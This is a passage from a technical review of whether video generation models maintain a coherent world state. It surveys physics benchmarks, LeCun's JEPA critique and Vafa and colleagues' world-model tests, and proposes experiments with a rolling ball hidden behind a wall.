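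The best scores rose quickly during 2026. The first four figures in the table come from *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the next from *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), and the last three from *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026).

| Published | System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| July 2026 | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
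| July 2026 | Cosmos 3 | 39.5 |
| July 2026 | LingBot-Video | 40.4 |
| September 2026 | StrucPhysVideo | 45.5 |
| November 2026 | Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| November 2026 | FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| November 2026 | Wan 2.2 with K2V | 55.0 |

The last row uses the same video model as the first, without further training. In K2V, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts what will happen, directs an image editor to draw the scene at important moments, and checks each picture. Wan 2.2 only fills in the video between those pictures. This raised Wan's score by almost 23 points. StrucPhysVideo similarly found that LingBot-Video and a smaller version of Wan 2.2 both scored highest with captions focused on physics. Wan evidently can generate physically plausible movement between two correct states but often fails to predict which state comes next.

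O'Mahony and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. The outcome of a physical process, such as a row of falling dominoes, depends on each state it passes through, but a diffusion model generates the whole clip in parallel. Its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can compute, however long the clip is. It's unclear whether five-second clips reach this limit, and the argument doesn't apply to models that generate frames in sequence. K2V predicts consequences better than Wan alone, but much of the improvement comes from the language model. The same may be true of Genie 4, where Gemini models help steer the simulation.

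Physics-IQ Verified tests prediction strictly, but it scores each of its three camera angles separately. A model could therefore show a ball landing in a different place in each view without any extra penalty.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures geometry and mechanics separately. Its software estimates the size, position, orientation and speed of objects in generated clips and checks, for example, whether a collision conserves momentum. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for clips generated from text.

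| Model | Following the prompt | Geometry | Motion and persistence | Materials, heat and light | Forces and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 42.8 | 51.1 | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 16.4 | 24.8 |
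| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Every model scored much lower on forces and conservation laws than on geometry, but the size of the gap depends partly on scoring thresholds that the researchers set by hand for each quantity. Errors in estimating speeds and masses from pixels may also lower the momentum scores. Comparing models on the same measure is safer. From Wan 2.1 to Wan 2.2, prompt following improved by eight points, but the geometry score fell by one and the score for forces and conservation laws fell by four. Better video does not always come with better mechanics, although Seedance 2.5, the best model overall, also led on forces.

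Other tests show the same gap between how things look and how they behave. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores clips with automatically generated questions. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. The automatic physics scores matched people's ratings less closely than the other scores did, so they are rough estimates.

*RigidBench* (2026) compared eight models that animate a still image. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the correct 3D paths of objects most closely, yet their frames had the lowest structural similarity to the reference video, while Wan 2.2's had the highest. A model can therefore score higher on structural similarity while predicting movement less accurately.

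These tests are also harder because single-camera video doesn't show scale, and software can't check whether a ball falls at the right speed without knowing its real size. *Principia* (2026) avoids this problem by filming two objects in each of more than 500 real scenes and checking a relation between their movements. For example, two balls dropped together from the same height should land together, whatever the scale of the scene.

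### Pixels or abstract features?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026 that generating video is the wrong way to build a world model. In an example reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a camera films one corner of a room. What it records next depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame contains no information about either.

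LeCun favors a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns video into abstract features and drops unpredictable details. The network then predicts the features of what comes next, and a robot can use these predictions to plan a sequence of actions.

The objection matters most for control. When a robot reaches for the cup, it needs the exact position of the handle, which covers only a few pixels, while most of the prediction error may come from the texture of a carpet. A model that predicts the carpet slightly better but the handle worse can have a lower training error and be less useful to the robot.

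LeCun's argument about data, however, supports learning from video. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much sensory information as there is in all the public text on the internet, and notes that infants learn a lot in their first three months, when they can hardly affect anything. He therefore disagrees with the developers of video generators mainly about what a network should predict. LeCun has a commercial interest in the question. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion.

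Defenders of generation reply that a generator doesn't need to predict who will walk into a room, because it samples one possible future and only has to keep that future coherent. They also argue that deciding in advance which details to drop is risky, since a chip in a cup's rim may be irrelevant to one task and essential to another. Finally, they point out that current generators already predict compressed latents. However, developers train the compressor to preserve how the video looks, not the information a robot needs.

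The few direct comparisons between the two approaches have had mixed results. In 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta planned a robot arm's actions with V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model they had adapted to robot actions, and with an early version of Nvidia's generator Cosmos. Planning each action took about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos, and the arm succeeded more often overall with V-JEPA 2. Also in 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues found that an earlier V-JEPA could distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, while models trained to predict pixels were close to chance. But Huang and colleagues recovered more accurate 3D points from the features of the generator Wan 2.1 than from those of V-JEPA.

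LeCun's requirement that a model predict the effects of actions is separate from his objection to predicting pixels. PEVA, a 2025 model by LeCun, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik and others, meets that requirement while generating images. It predicts what a person will see next from earlier video and the person's planned body movement. A generator trained only on captioned footage doesn't receive movement as an input, and text describes the force and direction of a push poorly.

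Some developers adapt a general video model to take actions as input. In 2025, Google DeepMind adapted Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show as a control program moved the arms. The generated trials predicted which of eight versions of the program would do better, and more than 1,600 real trials confirmed the predictions. This is strong evidence that a video model can become a useful predictor of the consequences of actions, and it supports the argument that agents can be tested in generated worlds. But DeepMind had trained the system on robot actions and trained it to keep several camera views consistent, so the result doesn't show what Veo could predict after learning from ordinary video alone. *World Models* treats as an open question whether passive video is enough or whether a model also needs interaction.

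### Why geometric consistency would not settle the claim

*The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) sets three requirements for a general world model: spatial consistency, consistency over time (including physical laws and cause and effect), and agreement between language and images. The evidence supports treating these separately. Kang and colleagues' models failed in a flat world where 3D geometry played no part, and the models that *PVBench* tested preserved an object's shape much better than its momentum. A generated street can also have perfect geometry even if everything on it stops moving whenever the camera turns away.

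Contradictions between views are evidence that a video model isn't tracking the state of the world, because no single state could have produced them. They aren't conclusive, since a model may represent the state correctly but render it badly. Agreement between views is weaker evidence that a model simulates the world, because multi-view 4D consistency doesn't restrict how postures and positions change over time. For example, views from all sides of a table could be perfectly consistent while showing a person walking through it.

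## What would show that a model maintains a coherent world state?

A model maintains a coherent world state if one set of facts about the scene accounts for everything it shows, from any camera and no matter how long something has been out of view. The state has to include whatever is off camera and update it by the scene's own rules. It also has to stay consistent whether someone tests it by turning the camera back, adding a second camera or pushing something.

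A rolling ball makes a simple test. It moves at 0.5 m per second along a smooth floor and reaches one end of a 2 m wall just as the camera turns away. Four seconds later the camera turns back. The ball has covered 0.5 × 4 = 2 m, so it should be at the far end. A model that tracks the ball shows it there. A model that stores only the ball's last seen position shows it at the near end. A model that keeps no record of the ball puts it anywhere or leaves it out.

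### Different histories that lead to the same state

The clearest formal test comes from work on sequence models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) studies worlds with a finite number of states, where each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Two histories that end in the same state allow the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states differ in at least one continuation, though it may be a long one. A model that has learned the states should therefore treat histories alike if they end in the same state (compression) and differently if they don't (distinction).

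A variant of Connect Four shows why checking only the next step isn't enough. Players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides, wrote them as lists of directions, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered street lengths, and some from random wandering. The last column shows how often a model still produced a valid route when each turn it chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn.

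| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same state treated alike | Differences between states captured | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered map | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three models seemed to have learned the map when tested on legal turns and with probes. But the two trained on shortest routes rarely treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent, and a few detours ruined most of their routes. The third model, trained on random wandering, did better. Random wandering reaches each intersection in many ways, but this variety may not be the whole explanation, because that model had three times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes through the altered map. Size can't explain the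 gap between those two models, since both had 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary video is probably more like the shortest routes, since people film along habitual paths.

Video has no finite list of states and no list of legal next frames, and Vafa and colleagues only suspect that their ideas extend to such cases. A video version of their tests could compare the distributions of generated continuations. To test compression, researchers could make two clips in which the ball rolls behind the wall at the same speed, but the camera pans left and back in one and tilts up and back in the other. The ball should come out at the same places and times in both sets of continuations.

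A test of distinction needs two clips that end on the same picture of the wall and the bare floor. In one, the ball went behind the wall at 0.5 m per second, and in the other at 0.25. The continuations should look alike at first and then differ, with the ball coming out four seconds after it went in for the faster clip and eight seconds for the slower one. A test that generates only one more second can't distinguish a model that tracks the ball from one that has lost it, just as a legal next move doesn't show that the random Connect Four program tracks the board.

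### What the model keeps when the task changes

A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses what it stores, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested how a model extrapolates from a few examples. They separately fine-tune a pretrained model on many small datasets in which the correct answers depend only on the true state, then compare its answers on new inputs. If the model relies on the state, inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

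They tried this on a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. After further training on examples of gravitational force, it predicted forces that did not follow Newton's law. They searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

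Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the board in the game Othello after a series of moves. The model often got pieces wrong, but its wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. It had kept enough of the state to predict a legal move. A video model could similarly keep enough of a scene to draw the next few frames without keeping track of a ball hidden behind a wall.

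For video, researchers could train a generator on a few dozen clips to output one number that depends on the state, such as the seconds until a hidden ball comes into view, and then test it with new camera paths, speeds and walls. They would also need to train a copy with random starting weights on the same examples, because the extra training may teach what the original model lacked. In the Othello test, the pretrained transformer gave matching answers for matching boards 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy without pretraining. A poor result is also ambiguous, since the model may hold the state in a form that brief training can't make use of.

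### Six tests and what they rule out

No single test covers everything a world state has to do. The six tests below are ordered roughly from evidence that a model contains a fact to evidence that the fact governs what happens in the videos it generates.

| Test | Question about the ball | A pass rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal readout | Can a probe find its position while it is out of sight? | The model has lost the information | A model that stores the fact and doesn't use it |
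| Intervention | If researchers change its stored speed, does it come out at a different time? | The stored fact has no effect | A model that keeps this fact but few others |
| Static revisit | Are the wall and floor the same when the camera returns? | The model has forgotten the place | A store of old frames |
| Change while unseen | Has the ball moved on by the right distance? | A frozen memory | A lucky habit, if the test uses only one speed |
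| Agreement between cameras | Do two cameras show it in the same place at the same instant? | A separate story for each view | Matching views of an impossible motion |
| Changed action | Does a softer push make it come out later? | Replay of one familiar event | Imitation of many similar events |

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows the danger of relying on an internal readout. It studies V-JEPA 2, whose predictor fills in the features that its encoder would compute for hidden regions. In the test clips, a ball moves across a textured background, and the researchers then hide the strip along which it travels. They compared the predictor's output with the encoder's features for two complete videos, one in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes. In the middle-sized version, the output was closer to the features of the continuing-ball video in 92% of scenes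 for the first quarter-second, and in none for the next quarter-second. The smaller and larger versions lost the ball about as quickly.

Probing only V-JEPA 2's encoder would have suggested that the model keeps track of hidden objects. After a box closed over a ball, a probe on the encoder's features could tell for the next 3.5 seconds whether the ball was inside, with a score of at least 0.91 out of 1. But when the encoder's probe was applied to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. The result also depends on the test setup. The middle-sized version kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training.

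Researchers should intervene while the ball is out of sight, so that the current pixels don't contradict the change. They would lower the stored speed from 0.5 to 0.25 m per second and check whether the ball comes out after eight seconds instead of four. If the model can still access earlier frames that show the faster ball, they must edit the features of those frames too. As a control, they also need to make edits of similar size in unrelated directions, which should not affect the timing. Ding used such controls in the experiment on an image generator whose viewpoint hardly responded to edits.

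A revisit test doesn't work if the camera never looks away. *MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 360 reference clips in which an object changes, goes out of view and returns. Software looked for the named object in the frames after its return, and the score, from 0 to 1, combined how often it found the object with how confident the detection was. No model scored above 0.6. LTX-Video came third with 0.33, but it barely moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. The detector also can't tell whether the object is in the right state, so it would count a ball left at the near end of the wall, or a new ball in the middle of the floor, as a return.

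WRBench, from *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, guards against this. An object clearly left and came back in only 2,073 of its 9,600 videos. The object came back in 3% of Kling 2.6's videos and 73% of GEN3C's. Because of the safeguard, some models' averages are based on very few clips.

To show that hiding an event causes a model to fail, researchers also need to test the model on the same event in full view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* makes this comparison for Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro in its benchmark, STEVO-Bench. Processes such as an air mattress deflating continued in 84.6% of videos when they stayed visible, so the models could evidently generate them, but in only 17.4% when something interrupted the view. Every model with camera controls kept the process going in less than 4% of its videos.

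A rolling ball is also a fairly easy case. In WRBench, events that moved an object to a new place raised the score for its state when the camera returned by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while events that changed it on the spot, such as folding or tipping over, lowered the score by 0.068. The ball test should therefore be paired with a test of an object that changes in place, such as a candle that burns down while the camera is away.

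A failure may come from the software that runs the model rather than from the model itself. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) argues that this software discards the state the models need. Researchers can check whether that caused a failure by repeating the test with the whole history in memory. Keeping the history wouldn't fix every failure, because V-JEPA 2's predictor lost the ball even though the earlier frames were still in its input.

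### Scoring the ball

Testing one speed isn't enough, because a model could pass the example above without tracking the ball. In films, moving objects often come back into view just as the camera finds them, so a model might show the ball coming out of the far end of the wall whatever its speed. Testing three speeds reveals whether it does this.

The camera returns after four seconds and keeps filming the wall. The score can be based on the ball's implied speed, which is the distance between where it disappears and where it reappears, divided by the time between the two. A ball that never comes out has an implied speed of zero.

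| True speed (m/s) | Where the ball should be after 4 seconds | Tracks the ball | Frozen memory | Always at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | behind the wall, due out at 8 seconds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | coming out at the far end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 m beyond the wall | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

A simple scoring rule compares the model with the best fixed guess:

score = 1 − (model's average error) / (average error of the best fixed guess)

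The best fixed guess here is 0.5 m per second, with an average error of about 0.17. A model that tracks the ball scores 1, a model that always shows it at the far end scores 0, and a frozen memory, which has an average error of 0.5, scores −2. If the rule had used the frozen memory as its zero point, always showing the ball at the far end would have scored 0.67 and looked like partial tracking.

Real balls slow down. One that loses 0.05 m per second every second would still be 0.4 m short of the far end of the wall after four seconds, so researchers should film several real rolls and treat the spread among them as the best achievable accuracy. A generator may also draw the ball moving at 0.4 m per second before it reaches the wall when the prompt asked for 0.5. *World Observer* handles such mismatches by scoring motion twice, once against the true event and once against the object's own movement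 before it left the view. Single-camera video doesn't reveal absolute size, so researchers can measure speed in wall lengths per second instead.

The score should come with a count of each type of failure, because the remedies differ. *World Observer* distinguishes four types of failure. An object can stay in the same place in the frame as the camera turns, disappear permanently, freeze, or return in a plausible but wrong state. Videos in which the camera never turned away should be counted separately.

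Several comparison clips guard against false passes:

- The same ball rolls past without a wall while the camera keeps watching, which shows whether the model can generate the motion at all.
- No ball rolls in, so none should come out.
- A ball stops in front of the wall, and a copy of the last frame is then the correct answer.
- A ball rolls out of the picture to the side instead of going behind the wall, and nothing should appear at the far end.

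Xie and Alanwar found the last kind of control essential when they tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1, which generates video in sequence. In their test, a moving box closed over a ball and later opened. The model gave a ball a higher probability than when the box had never held one, which suggested that it remembered the contents. But the probability was about the same when the ball had left the picture just as the box closed, so the model had retained only that the scene contained a ball. When the box stood still, the model gave the ball a higher probability than in this control in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two.

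A test also needs enough scenes to give a precise result. Xie and Alanwar used 60 scenes for each point in time, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 400 scenes for each point in time.

### Asking several questions about one history

Suppose a loose rug behind the wall stops the ball half the time. A generator should then show the ball coming out in some runs and not in others. If researchers generate the view from the far end in one run and the view from above in another, the two will disagree half the time, even if each run is coherent. In general, two independent runs disagree about an outcome of probability p with probability 2p(1 − p). Disagreement between separate runs is therefore no evidence against a world state. Reusing the random noise doesn't solve the problem, because a given pixel shows different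 parts of the scene from different cameras.

A test of whether a model's views agree must compare views that share a history. The model can generate both views together, but they may match only because of attention between the cameras. It can also generate one view first and take it as input for the other, which tests whether facts it has already shown constrain what it shows later. The most demanding test saves the model's whole memory while a ball is hidden behind a wall, where a rug may have stopped it, and continues from that copy several times with different cameras. The continuations agree only if the memory already settles whether the rug stopped the ball.

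A model may reasonably leave such a fact open until someone looks. A single viewer would never notice, provided that the model stays consistent with whatever it has shown. Leaving it open matters when two people explore the same world at once and look behind the wall from opposite ends. Savov and colleagues avoid this problem by using reference cameras to generate the events before any user's view of them.

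A score for agreement between cameras should compare the two rates of disagreement:

agreement = 1 − (disagreement with a shared history) / (disagreement between separate runs)

The score is 1 for a model that maintains one state and 0 for a model that generates each view independently. The measure works only for events with uncertain outcomes, such as the ball and the rug. If the ball always comes out, separate runs also agree, and their agreement shows only that the model can predict the event. The position test instead requires an event with one correct answer.

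### Training the same model with and without multi-view footage

These tests could show that a model maintains a world state, but not that it learned to do so from single-view video. To test that, researchers must control the training data. They would train one model from scratch on footage known to be single-view, then train copies of the same architecture with synchronized multi-view footage of moving scenes replacing a measured share of the data, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and compare the results.

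A simulator makes the single-view set easy to verify, because it can film every event with exactly one camera and record how fast the camera and the objects moved. Real footage could come from a six-camera collection like the one used for Full-4D. Keeping one camera's footage of each event would give a verified single-view set, and keeping all six would give a multi-view set of the same events.

The comparison must keep total hours of footage the same, so that multi-view footage replaces other footage instead of adding to it. Six views of one event also mean fewer different events, so another copy of the model should train on the same clips paired at random, without information about which clips show the same moment. Data and model size must vary independently, over at least three values each. Each version needs several training runs, since chance alone can produce large differences.

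A model trained on single-view clips has never had to generate views from two cameras at once, so it might fail because the task is unfamiliar. All the copies, and a network with random weights, should therefore get the same brief training on the task using only static scenes, then be tested on moving scenes. As in Vafa and colleagues' work on extrapolation, the informative result is how well each model generalizes from a small amount of new data.

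The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Single-view model as data and size grow | Effect of adding multi-view footage |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency is emergent | Cameras come to agree almost as well as in real footage | Small |
| Single-view video teaches a prior that training can unlock | Cameras still disagree, but the model needs fewer multi-view examples | Large from a small share, and larger for bigger models |
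| Single-view video teaches little about this | Cameras still disagree, and the model needs as many multi-view examples as before | Grows only with the amount added |

Experiments should also vary the share of static scenes in the training data. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* suggests that camera-controlled models freeze the world because their most varied camera movements come from renderings of static scenes. If so, the footage that best teaches 3D geometry may also teach a model to stop all motion whenever the camera turns. A single-view model could then get better at revisiting static scenes and worse at the rolling ball.

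Existing studies cover parts of this design. WRBench compared two sizes of Wan with the same kind of camera control. The score for the state of objects that return to view fell from 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 with 14 billion. Fewer than a fifth of the videos from either model could be judged, and the training data differed, so the result is evidence against a large benefit from size but doesn't prove that larger models do worse.

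Xie and Alanwar trained the smallest V-JEPA 2 for 16,000 more steps on ordinary video, having it fill in a region hidden throughout each clip. The model then continued to represent a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it went out of sight, but it still didn't do so for a stationary one. When they added clips with other kinds of hidden regions, including some that were visible at first, the model represented the ball as staying where it was last seen. The experiment shows that what persists depends on training choices and not only on scale. However, the footage included first-person and robot video, and Xie and Alanwar didn't vary the amount of multi-view material.

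It also shows that training can teach a model a habit that looks like a world state. After 3,000 steps on simulated boxes, the middle-sized model always predicted that a ball was still inside a box that had closed over it. On the earlier test with a hidden strip, it kept predicting the ball for more than a second even when the final frames showed that the ball was gone. Its accuracy on IntPhys, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, rose from 84% to 93%, but similar training without the task of predicting what was in the boxes raised it to 94%. Such a gain is therefore weak evidence of a world state, and a decisive experiment has to include cases in which the ball really has gone.
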